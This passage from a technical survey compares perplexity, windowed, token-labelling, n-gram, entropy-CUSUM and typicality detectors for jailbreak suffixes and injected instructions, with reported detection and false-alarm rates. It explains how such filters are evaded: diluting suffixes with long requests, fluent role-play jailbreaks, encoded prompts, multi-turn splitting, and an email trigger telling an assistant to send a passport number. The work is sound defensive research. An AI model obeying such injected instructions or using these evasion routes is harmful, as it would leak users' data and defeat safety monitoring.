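To reduce false alarms on harmless prompts with huge perplexities, they also used prompt length. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were longer because each consisted of a complete request plus a suffix. They trained LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and token count. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and gives recall more weight. On test data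 without human-written jailbreaks, the classifier scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working suffix prompts in the test set. Its F2 scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. However, those prompts came from the same seven collections as the training data, so this figure is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on new kinds of traffic. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

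### How length dilutes the score

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, reproduced the GPT-2 measurements and looked more closely at the role of length. Among the attack prompts, perplexity fell steadily as length rose. The post argues that this follows from the way perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a request has $n_r$ tokens with mean surprisal $\bar{s}_r$, and a suffix has $n_a$ tokens with mean surprisal $\bar{s}_a$. If the request has little effect on how probable the suffix is, then

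$$\ln\mathrm{PPL}=\frac{n_r\,\bar{s}_r+n_a\,\bar{s}_a}{n_r+n_a}$$

The post used this formula to simulate prompts, with requests of about 15 tokens at a perplexity of 10 and suffixes of about 28 tokens at a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points almost exactly overlapped the real ones. A prompt with those values has an overall perplexity of about 1,600. Lengthening the request to 100 tokens lowers this to 55, and lengthening it to 1,000 tokens lowers it to 12, barely above the request's own 10. In the post's own data, prompts of nearly 1,000 tokens with a working suffix were hard to distinguish from those without one.

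The two-number classifier therefore relied partly on the attacked requests being short. If an attacker pasted the same suffix after a long document, the input would fall in a region where all the classifier's training examples were harmless. Averaging may also help explain why some short harmless prompts had extreme scores, since one or two rare words dominate the mean when there are few others.

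Take a text of 500 tokens in which 480 have a surprisal of 2 nats and 20 have a surprisal of 8. Without the 20 odd tokens, the perplexity would be $e^{2}$, or 7.4. With them, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{480\times 2+20\times 8}{500}\right)=e^{2.24}\approx 9.4$$

Perplexity ordinarily varies between texts by much more than this difference. But if the 20 odd tokens are adjacent, a 20-token window over them has a perplexity of $e^{8}$, or about 2,980. The whole-text perplexity would exceed 1,000 only if the request before them were no more than four tokens long.

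### Windowed perplexity

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both whole-prompt and windowed perplexity. Their windowed filter cuts the prompt into consecutive 10-token chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. With 20-token chunks, a chunk could straddle the start of the suffix in the example above, with ten tokens on each side, and its perplexity would be only $e^{5}$, or 148. With 10-token chunks, a 20-token suffix always contains at least one complete chunk.

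The test used five open chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, and each model calculated the perplexity of the prompts it received. The threshold was the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection, so that no request without a suffix would trigger the filter. The windowed filter caught every attack on all five models. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of attacks on one model, ChatGLM-6B, and none on the others.

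The table gives the share of prompts that each filter falsely flagged in AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions for chatbots.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues say it is untenable to lose about one harmless query in ten. They suggest using a flag to trigger another defence, such as paraphrasing the prompt before it reaches the model, or as evidence in a wider effort to identify malicious users. Their reference data probably causes part of the problem, since the AdvBench requests are short commands in plain English and ordinary instructions vary far more.

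Windowed filters are more likely to raise false alarms on longer texts, because each window is another chance to cross the threshold. If one in a thousand harmless 10-token chunks crosses it, and chunks behave independently, about 5% of harmless 500-token prompts will contain at least one such chunk.

The chipmaker NVIDIA limits the number of checks by scoring only the beginning and end of a prompt. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documentation describes a filter that scores prompts of more than 20 words with the large version of GPT-2. At the default threshold of about 1,846, it detects 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, which guarantees 49 detections, so the recall is less impressive than it looks. When the filter ran inside the main program, the average check took 157 milliseconds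 on a graphics processor and more than three seconds on an ordinary processor. If the detector is unreachable, the system lets requests through without telling the user.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity threshold against injected instructions. It worked extremely well against a search method that leaves unreadable tokens in an email, but poorly against attacks in readable language. A perplexity detector also flagged none of the 3,000 records that Pratap and colleagues collected with readable jailbreaks, at any of five thresholds.

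### Labelling individual tokens

A window of fixed length finds an odd stretch but doesn't mark where it begins and ends. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead give each token a label $c_t$, which is 0 for normal text and 1 for part of an attack. A normal token costs its surprisal $s_t$ under the scoring model. For attack tokens, they assume that the search picks uniformly among all $V$ printable tokens, so each costs $\ln V$. The method chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

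$$\min_{c}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_t)\,s_t+c_t\ln V\big]+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|c_{t+1}-c_t|+\mu\sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises every switch between normal and attack labels, which favours long unbroken stretches of the same label. The $\mu$ term makes attack labels more or less likely overall. An algorithm can find the best labels in one forward and one backward pass through the text. It ignores the surprisal of the first token, which is always high because the token has no preceding context.

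The default settings are $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $\ln V$ is 10.8 nats, so the penalty for labelling a token as an attack is 9.8. If a rare word with a surprisal of 15 nats appears in the middle of a normal sentence, labelling it as an attack would lower its penalty by 5.2 but add 20 for each of two switches, so it stays normal. If a prompt ends with 20 tokens of 12 nats each, their total penalty is 240 as normal text but 216 as an attack (196 for the tokens and 20 for one switch), so the method marks the whole stretch as an attack.

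These settings would miss the suffix in the dilution example, because labeling its 20 tokens as normal text gives a loss of 160 nats, compared with 216 for labeling them as an attack. The method flags tokens about as improbable as random ones, whereas a windowed filter flags tokens less probable than those in its reference data. Setting $\mu$ to $-5$ would lower the attack loss to 136 nats and catch the suffix, but it would also raise the risk of flagging harmless text.

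Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and 107 requests without them. With tuned settings, it separated the two sets perfectly under all eight scoring models, which ranged from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 13B. About 99% of the tokens marked by the small GPT-2 belonged to a suffix, and it marked 96% of all suffix tokens. This model needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor, so detecting gibberish doesn't require a large model. But all the prompts without suffixes were natural-language requests from the same source, so the test doesn't show how the method would treat source code or equations.

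A variant of the method reports the probability that each token belongs to an attack and the probability that the prompt contains one, instead of yes-or-no labels. A reviewer can then see the suspicious passage highlighted, which isn't possible with a single perplexity score.

### Counting token pairs in a trillion tokens

All the filters so far run a neural network over the prompt. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the network with a table of counts. An N-gram model predicts a token from the $N-1$ tokens before it, using how often each sequence occurred in a corpus. Theirs uses pairs of tokens, counted over a trillion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, forum posts and code. Writing $C$ for a count and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the probability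 is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\frac{C(x_{t-1},x_t)+1}{C(x_{t-1})+V}$$

The added 1 keeps pairs that never occurred from getting a probability of zero. The filter slides an 8-token window along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs in each window. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, which passes 99.9% of held-out real text. The same threshold also passed 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of instructions.

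This threshold is higher than the perplexity of guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary. The count model can do worse than guessing because it gives very low probabilities to unseen pairs that start with a common token. If a token occurs a billion times in the corpus and some other token never follows it, that pair has a probability of about one in a billion, or a surprisal of 20.7 nats. If the other pairs in a window have 4 nats each, one unseen pair, such as in a new brand name, gives the window a perplexity of about 600, and two give about 6,500, so both windows pass. Three give about 71,000, and the filter flags the prompt.

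Scoring a prompt requires only table lookups, so it doesn't need a graphics processor. A reviewer can see which token pairs raised the score and which part of the corpus, such as Reddit or code, they usually come from. The table also puts scores on the same scale for every chat model, whereas thresholds on neural perplexity depend on the scoring model. However, the filter compares only neighbouring tokens and can't assess whether a sentence makes sense.

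The filter stopped nearly all suffixes from GCG and from a second search method based on random changes. But when attackers accounted for the filter, it lowered the strongest attack's average success rate across ten open models only from 89% to 82%.

### Harmless text that scores high

Alon and Kamfonas found several of the false alarms that Shi and colleagues expected. Perplexity was high for prompts with code, mathematical expressions, non-English words, misspellings or irregular symbols, particularly in short messages. NVIDIA likewise warns of significantly more false alarms on code and languages other than English. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which tracks changes in entropy to find more fluent attacks, also lists technical documentation and specialist jargon as sources of false alarms.

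To measure the effect of language, Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, without any suffix, and ran them through the N-gram filter. It flagged 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French, 52% of the Polish and 69% of the Finnish. The filter generally flagged requests in languages with many word endings most often, but it flagged only 1% of the Russian requests and none of the Chinese or Korean ones, even though the corpus was officially English-only.

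Boreiko and colleagues infer from the low rates that the corpus contained some text in other languages. The low rates could also result from the formula. If the first token of a pair hardly occurs in the corpus, every possible next token gets a probability of about one in 32,000. A window full of such pairs then has a perplexity of about 32,000, which is below the threshold. Both real text and gibberish could therefore pass if they are in a script that the corpus barely covers.

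Better scoring models should reduce some of these false alarms. GPT-2 was trained mainly on curated web pages, and a model trained on more code and more languages will predict both better. But no model can predict a random identifier in a web address. Each character drawn at random from 62 letters and digits carries 4.1 nats, so a token covering two of them averages about 8.3 nats, slightly more than the suffix tokens in the dilution example.

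Entropy offers a possible way to tell such strings from attacks. The LessWrong post observes that surprisal and entropy usually rise and fall together in normal text, whereas suffix tokens have high surprisal even where the model was fairly sure what would come next. It therefore proposes the score

$$\frac{s_t-H_t}{\ln V}$$

which is near 0 for normal text and mostly between 0.5 and 1 for tokens in a GCG suffix. Inside a random identifier, as in a list of passwords, the entropy is high too, so the score should stay near 0. The post compares only the request and suffix parts of attack prompts, gives no false-positive rate, and leaves the idea untested on code or web addresses.

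Very short messages need a different remedy. Alon and Kamfonas couldn't compute perplexity for one-word prompts such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. Scoring these replies together with the preceding turns of the conversation would supply the missing context, but a long conversation would dilute the score again unless the average covered only the new message.

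### Encoded text and characters per token

Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or another encoding that the main model can read but a guard model can't. Perplexity doesn't reliably detect these prompts. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) scored ordinary and encoded prompts with three small models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate them. One reason may be the low entropy that also makes repetitive text look normal. A binary message uses only two digits, so if each digit is a token, a model that has recognised the pattern should average at most about 0.69 nats of loss per token.

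Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, use a signal that takes less computation, the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has long tokens only for strings that were frequent in its training data. Common English words are therefore often a single token, while an enciphered word splits into several short ones. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter-shift cipher, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. Any system already has to tokenize a prompt for the model, so the filter adds only a division and a comparison.

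They encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: binary, Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), a letter-shift cipher, reversed text, and similar-looking digits in place of letters. They then set one threshold for each of four tokenizers, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. These thresholds separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy and worked on texts as short as about three tokens. To detect an encoded passage hidden in normal text, they slid a 5-token window along the prompt so that the normal text doesn't dilute the score, as in windowed perplexity.

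Chinese and Arabic cause false alarms here too, since ordinary text in these languages has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a check that recognises such scripts and exempts them from the threshold. It uses the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which splits most Chinese and Arabic characters into several pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded text in those scripts.

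## Jailbreaks and injected instructions written in ordinary language

Many attackers write ordinary sentences instead of searching for token strings that break a model's restrictions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of dialogues (696) used impersonation or a fictional scenario. A fluent jailbreak of this kind may contain no improbable tokens. Injected instructions can be just as readable. For example, an email might include a polite line asking an assistant to forward a passport number.

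### Public jailbreaks and a filter that never fired

Pratap and colleagues tested whether six defences stop fluent attacks. Most of the defences' developers had tested them mainly on machine-made attacks. The team ran 100 public jailbreak prompts on Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6, which are open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One prompt asks the model to play the experts in a group of plane-crash survivors who must trade knowledge with a remote village for food. The team used a guard model, Llama Guard 3, to classify whether each answer complied with the harmful request, and three people checked some of its labels.

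The perplexity filter used a 10-token window and five thresholds. Combining 100 prompts, six models and the five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter raised no alarm on any of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded. The reported success rates imply that 260 of these came from Granite 4.1, 55 from Phi-4, 25 from Gemma 4 and 6 from DeepSeek-R1. OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused every time.

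The filter's failure to flag any prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. Pratap and colleagues give the thresholds as $k=2$, 3, 5, 7 and 10 but don't say what $k$ measures. It can hardly be perplexity itself, because almost any prompt contains a 10-token stretch with a perplexity above 2. It may be a multiple of some baseline, but without a formula readers can't tell how close the prompts came to triggering the filter. The team also didn't run harmless prompts or optimised suffixes through the same filter, so they can't rule out that it was set so that nothing could trigger it. Still, the finding is consistent with the failure of Alon and Kamfonas's classifier on human-written jailbreaks.

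Pratap and colleagues also report that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, about 27%, in which no perplexity score exceeded the threshold, so these aren't perplexity detections. They don't define this rule either. Its name suggests that it compares the number of tokens with some other measure of length, as the characters-per-token test for encoded prompts does. Without harmless prompts for comparison, there is no way to know how much ordinary traffic the rule would remove.

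The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 11.5% with the filter, but the filter probably didn't cause this small drop. On Gemma 4, the success rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter. A filter that can only remove prompts can't make a jailbreak more likely to work, so at least some of the differences must come from chance variation in the models' answers or the judge's labels.

The prompts' fluency is the obvious reason for their low perplexity. They also came from Reddit, GitHub and other public sites, so the scoring model may have seen them in training, which could lower their perplexity further.

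A much larger sample of real conversations also shows little difference in perplexity. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations from chatbot logs and from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference. They analysed about 104,000 of them, using Gemma 3 1B to compute the mean surprisal of each message. They compared groups by Cliff's delta, $\delta$, which is the chance that a random jailbreak message scores higher than a random normal one, minus the chance that it scores lower. This is the AUROC on a different scale:

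$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

For mean surprisal, $\delta$ was between −0.15 and 0.15, so the AUROC was between 0.425 and 0.575, close to chance. However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak only if a classifier rated the user's messages as toxic. This criterion could include insults and miss polite requests for harmful information, such as a bomb recipe for a novel, so the results are better evidence about abusive messages than about carefully disguised ones.

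### Instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries

In the Google DeepMind tests by Shi and colleagues, the attacker's email contains a trigger, a passage that tells an email assistant to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The team generated triggers with three automated methods:

- Beam Search starts from a plain request and appends random tokens, keeping those that make the assistant more likely to obey. It leaves strings such as "Competitive thinks shipped UNT Youtube ascent Finale".
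- Actor Critic uses one model to propose triggers and another to suggest improvements, and writes ordinary sentences.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, tries many rewordings and keeps the most promising. It also writes ordinary sentences.

The first tests used early versions of Gemini 1.5, in its smaller Flash and larger Pro sizes.

| Model | Attack | Triggers flagged | False-positive rate |
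|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Beam Search | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Beam Search | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, triggers made against Gemma 2 | Beam Search | 90% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Actor Critic | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TAP | 0% | 1% |

The team also tried windowed perplexity on the unreadable triggers. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, flagging 81% of the triggers with no false positives and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

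Their later tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash seem to contradict these results. This time they put the trigger in a calendar entry, and again set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows how often attacks using each method's best trigger stole the passport number.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% |
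| TAP | 100% | 99.8% |

The filter flags most unreadable triggers but does less to stop Beam Search than that might suggest, mainly because the two tables measure different things, though the model and setting also differ. The detection rate is the share of all triggers that the filter flags. The success rate is for the single trigger that does best with the filter in place, because an attacker needs only one that works and can send it to many people.

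Suppose that Beam Search produces 16 triggers and the filter flags 11 of them. The detection rate is 69%. If one of the other five works in 98% of conversations, the success rate is 98%. Even a much better filter would leave the attacker good odds. With a 90% chance of detecting each trigger independently, the probability that at least one of the 16 gets through is

$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81$$

Some Beam Search triggers pass, possibly because the search starts from a readable request. A trigger that needed only a few random tokens would still be mostly ordinary language.

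Attackers who know about a defence can also optimise against it, so results on fixed attacks tend to overstate the protection it gives.

### Adding up small changes in entropy

Some search methods produce suffixes that are readable but not quite like human prose. AutoDAN, for example, builds its suffix from left to right, choosing each token for both its effect on the model and its readability. The suffix may contain no stretch improbable enough for windowed perplexity to detect.

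In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues of University College London look instead for a lasting rise in entropy. They reason that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from. If the model gives nearly all the probability to one word, any other choice has high surprisal, but if fifty words are plausible, the search can pick the one that best serves the attack and the text will still read naturally. A fluent suffix may therefore have ordinary perplexity but an unusual number of high-entropy positions.

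Their detector uses change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for noticing when a steady process has shifted. It starts by measuring what level of entropy is normal. For this it uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. From the entropies $H_i^{\text{sys}}$ of its tokens, the detector computes a centre and a spread:

$$\hat\mu_0=\mathrm{median}\big(H_i^{\text{sys}}\big)\qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_0=1.4826\times\mathrm{median}\big(|H_i^{\text{sys}}-\hat\mu_0|\big)$$

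Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. The factor 1.4826 puts the spread on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The detector then expresses the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message as a number of spreads above or below the centre:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

It adds these values up as it reads, but never lets the total fall below zero. This is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

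$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)\qquad\qquad W_0=0$$

The constant $k$ makes the total rise more slowly, and it is 0 in the main experiments. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began one token after the total was last zero.

In an invented example, the system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1.4, 2.0, 2.3, 1.7 and 2.6 nats. Their median is 2.0. The absolute distances from it are 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3, so the spread is 0.445. The user's message is a five-token request followed by a suffix, and the threshold $h$ is 5.

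| Token | Part of the message | Entropy $H_t$ | $Z_t$ | Cumulative sum $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | request | 1.6 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | request | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | request | 1.5 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | request | 1.8 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | suffix | 2.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 7 | suffix | 2.5 | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| 8 | suffix | 3.0 | 2.25 | 5.17 |

The alarm goes off at token 8. The total was last zero at token 5, so the detector correctly places the start of the suffix at token 6. None of the three suffix tokens is extreme on its own. If token 6 alone had been unusual, with a $Z_t$ of 3, the total would have risen to 3 and then gradually fallen as ordinary tokens followed.

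Long messages are a weakness when $k$ is 0, because the total can drift further by chance the longer it runs. If the values of $Z_t$ in a harmless message were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average peak would be about 13 after 100 tokens and 63 after 2,500. A positive $k$ counteracts this drift but also suppresses real signals. On LLaMA-2-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that raising $k$ to 0.5 reduced the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, from 0.82 to 0.77.

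### How well the cumulative sum works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. The attacks were harmful requests with suffixes from five search methods, including AutoDAN and the older GCG. The harmless prompts were instructions, plus questions in several languages. The results on LLaMA-2-7B were as follows:

| Score | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.67 | 0.46 |
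| Windowed perplexity, best window (15 tokens) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cumulative sum of entropy | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Cumulative sum of surprisal | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The gap between 0.46 and 0.88 is not a fair measure of the improvement over plain perplexity, because the researchers picked harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of the three most fluent kinds of attack. Whole-prompt perplexity could therefore do little better than chance. This is a sensible test of whether entropy adds information, but it doesn't show how plain perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic.

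When half the prompts are attacks, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Whole-prompt perplexity does no better than that, so the useful comparison is between the best window, with an F1 of 0.74, and the cumulative sum of entropy, with 0.82. Across all six models tested, from the LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the cumulative sum had an F1 of 0.77 to 0.85, against 0.74 to 0.83 for the best window. On Vicuna-7B the two were practically equal in F1, and the window had the higher AUROC.

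In the bottom row of the table, accumulating surprisal worked even better than accumulating entropy, so the gain doesn't depend on entropy. This suggests that the main signal is many small deviations in a row, whichever quantity the detector adds up. The researchers still used entropy in their main tests because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

The detector locates suffixes fairly well. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20.5% were harmless prompts. With windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, depending on the window, partly because many windows straddled the boundary. Together with the F1 score, the detector's 20.5% figure implies that it flagged roughly a fifth of all harmless prompts. The harmless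 prompts in the test were harder than average, but the rate is still far too high for a system that blocks whatever it flags.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested whether the threshold suits unseen attacks, by setting it using four of the attack methods and testing it on the fifth. With $k$ at 0, the average F1 was 0.47 for the cumulative sum and 0.48 for the best window, so the cumulative sum no longer had a lead over windowed perplexity. Both F1 scores are low partly because each of these tests contained far more harmless prompts than attacks. The AUROCs remained comparable and high, so both measures still ranked new attacks above most harmless prompts, but it was difficult to choose a threshold that also suited the new attack method.

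All the attacks in these tests were suffixes added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave the study of instructions planted in web pages or tool results to future work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a similar cumulative sum over token-by-token perplexity to find where an injected passage begins in a document, but reports no implementation.

### Entropy as a gate for a guard model

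Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the cumulative sum to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a guard model that took about half a second per prompt. Prompts with a low score skip the guard and count as harmless. This filtering step adds very little computation.

They tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate reduced calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 22.3% and calls to the second by 16.7%. A higher threshold reduced calls by 42.2% and 33.8% without lowering the combined F1, to two decimals, below that of the guard alone. Under the same F1 requirement, the best windowed-perplexity gates reduced calls by 18.2% and 13.5%, and whole-prompt perplexity reduced them by almost nothing. These reductions may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using results from the same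 stream.

The F1 score does not show a small loss of protection. With the first version of Llama Guard, the higher threshold raised precision from 0.77 to 0.81 but lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, so the system missed about 22 more of the 724 attacks. This kind of gate cannot raise recall, because it only reduces the number of prompts the guard checks.

The more serious risk comes from attacks unlike those in the stream, which all had optimised suffixes. A human-written jailbreak may cause no lasting rise in entropy, and the gate would then pass it without calling the guard model, which might have detected it. Developers could safely use a gate to reduce guard-model calls on such traffic only if they had also tested it on fluent jailbreaks.

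### Harm that lies only in the meaning

An attack tends to leave a statistical trace when the attacker chooses tokens for their effect on the model rather than for a reader. Simple perplexity can detect the strong trace in gibberish suffixes. The trace is weaker and spread over many tokens in suffixes found by searches that also reward fluency, so a detector has to combine evidence across tokens. A person who writes a role-play prompt or a plausible instruction in an email chooses words much as any other writer does, so token probabilities don't reliably indicate that the request is harmful.

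Better statistics can't help when the scores carry no sign of an attack, as another part of the audit by Pratap and colleagues illustrates. They split harmful requests into four harmless-looking turns, scored each turn for harmfulness with either a keyword rule or a language model, and applied a cumulative sum to the scores. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of these (12.1% recall). It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations without a successful jailbreak. Flagging 15.1% of all conversations at random would have caught more of the jailbreaks. The cumulative sum needs scores that rise once an attack begins, but each turn here looked harmless on its own.

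A model's internal states may help identify harmful prompts even when its output probabilities are of little use. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed entropy at several depths of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B by converting the models' intermediate states directly into next-token predictions. A prompt's average entropy was a poor indicator of whether it was harmful. The trend in entropy from the first token to the last was a better indicator, especially in the middle layers, but this signal weakened at the final layer. For harmful prompts, entropy trended downwards in Llama and Qwen but upwards in Gemma, so a rule based only on rising entropy would not work for all three models.

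This result is not yet good evidence about fluent jailbreaks, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, which contains short, plain commands, and two similar collections. The separation also weakened when Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts written in a similar style, which suggests that part of the signal is style. They call the result a diagnostic finding, not a finished detector. Other detectors compare whole internal representations instead of entropies.

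For injected instructions, a monitor can check whether the assistant's action fits the user's request. Shi and colleagues gave a separate model only the request and the proposed response, without the retrieved text, and asked whether the response was plausible. For example, a request to summarize a meeting invitation gives the assistant no reason to write a passport number into the calendar. Against the same fixed triggers that had evaded the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, this check reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less for all three methods. It works equally well on readable and unreadable triggers because the triggers aren't part of the separate model's input. It is weaker against attacks whose goal resembles the user's. If someone asks the assistant to forward their work emails, a planted instruction that only changes the recipient may look plausible.

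Classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions can also respond to meaning, but they raise false alarms too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that such detectors, at their default thresholds, flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a routine message confirming a password change. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), classifiers that use a model's internal activations can learn similar shortcuts, such as reacting to the length or formatting of a tool's output instead of the instruction hidden in it.

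## Typicality tests

The perplexity filters described so far flag text only when its surprisal is unusually high, so they miss repetitive text and other anomalies with unusually low surprisal. A typicality test compares a text's mean surprisal with the value expected for ordinary data, and flags a large difference in either direction.

### The typical set

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times. Heads has a surprisal of 0.511 nats and tails 0.916, so the entropy is 0.673 nats per flip. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a mean surprisal of 0.511 nats. It is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. But more than $10^{290}$ sequences contain exactly 600 heads, and together they have a probability of about 2.6%, compared with about $10^{-222}$ for all heads.

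Over 1,000 flips, the mean surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.0063 nats, so the all-heads sequence is about 26 standard deviations below the expected value. A one-sided test for high surprisal accepts this sequence because no other sequence has a lower surprisal. A two-sided test with a margin of two standard deviations flags it because the test accepts only sequences with 570 to 630 heads.

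The sequences within the margin form a typical set. For a source with entropy $H$ per symbol and a margin $\varepsilon$, the condition for membership is

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

If the symbols are independent, like coin flips, the probability that a sequence falls in the typical set approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer, however small the margin.

### Testing batches

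Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a test for the kinds of image model that had misranked house numbers a year earlier. The test takes a batch of $M$ images and flags the whole batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\varepsilon$$

These models have no simple formula for their entropy, so the group estimated $\hat H$ by averaging $-\ln p(x)$ over the training images. This worked much better than averaging over images sampled from the model. To set the margin, they drew many random batches of size $M$ from held-out normal images, computed the left-hand side for each, and took the value that 99% of the batches stayed below. This resampling method, called the bootstrap, aims for a false-positive rate of 1% without assuming a particular distribution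 of scores.

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces, and ImageNet is a large, varied collection of photographs.

| Model and reference data | Batches drawn from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
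| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A standard t-test for a difference in average likelihood did almost as well, flagging 44% of the two-image SVHN batches. The improvement over the 2018 results therefore seems to come from testing for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and from pooling evidence across images, more than from the bootstrap.

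Larger batches don't help in the last row. PixelCNN gave the letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, so averaging over more images didn't separate the two. A test that also used the images themselves flagged every batch of ten.

### Single items and drifting traffic

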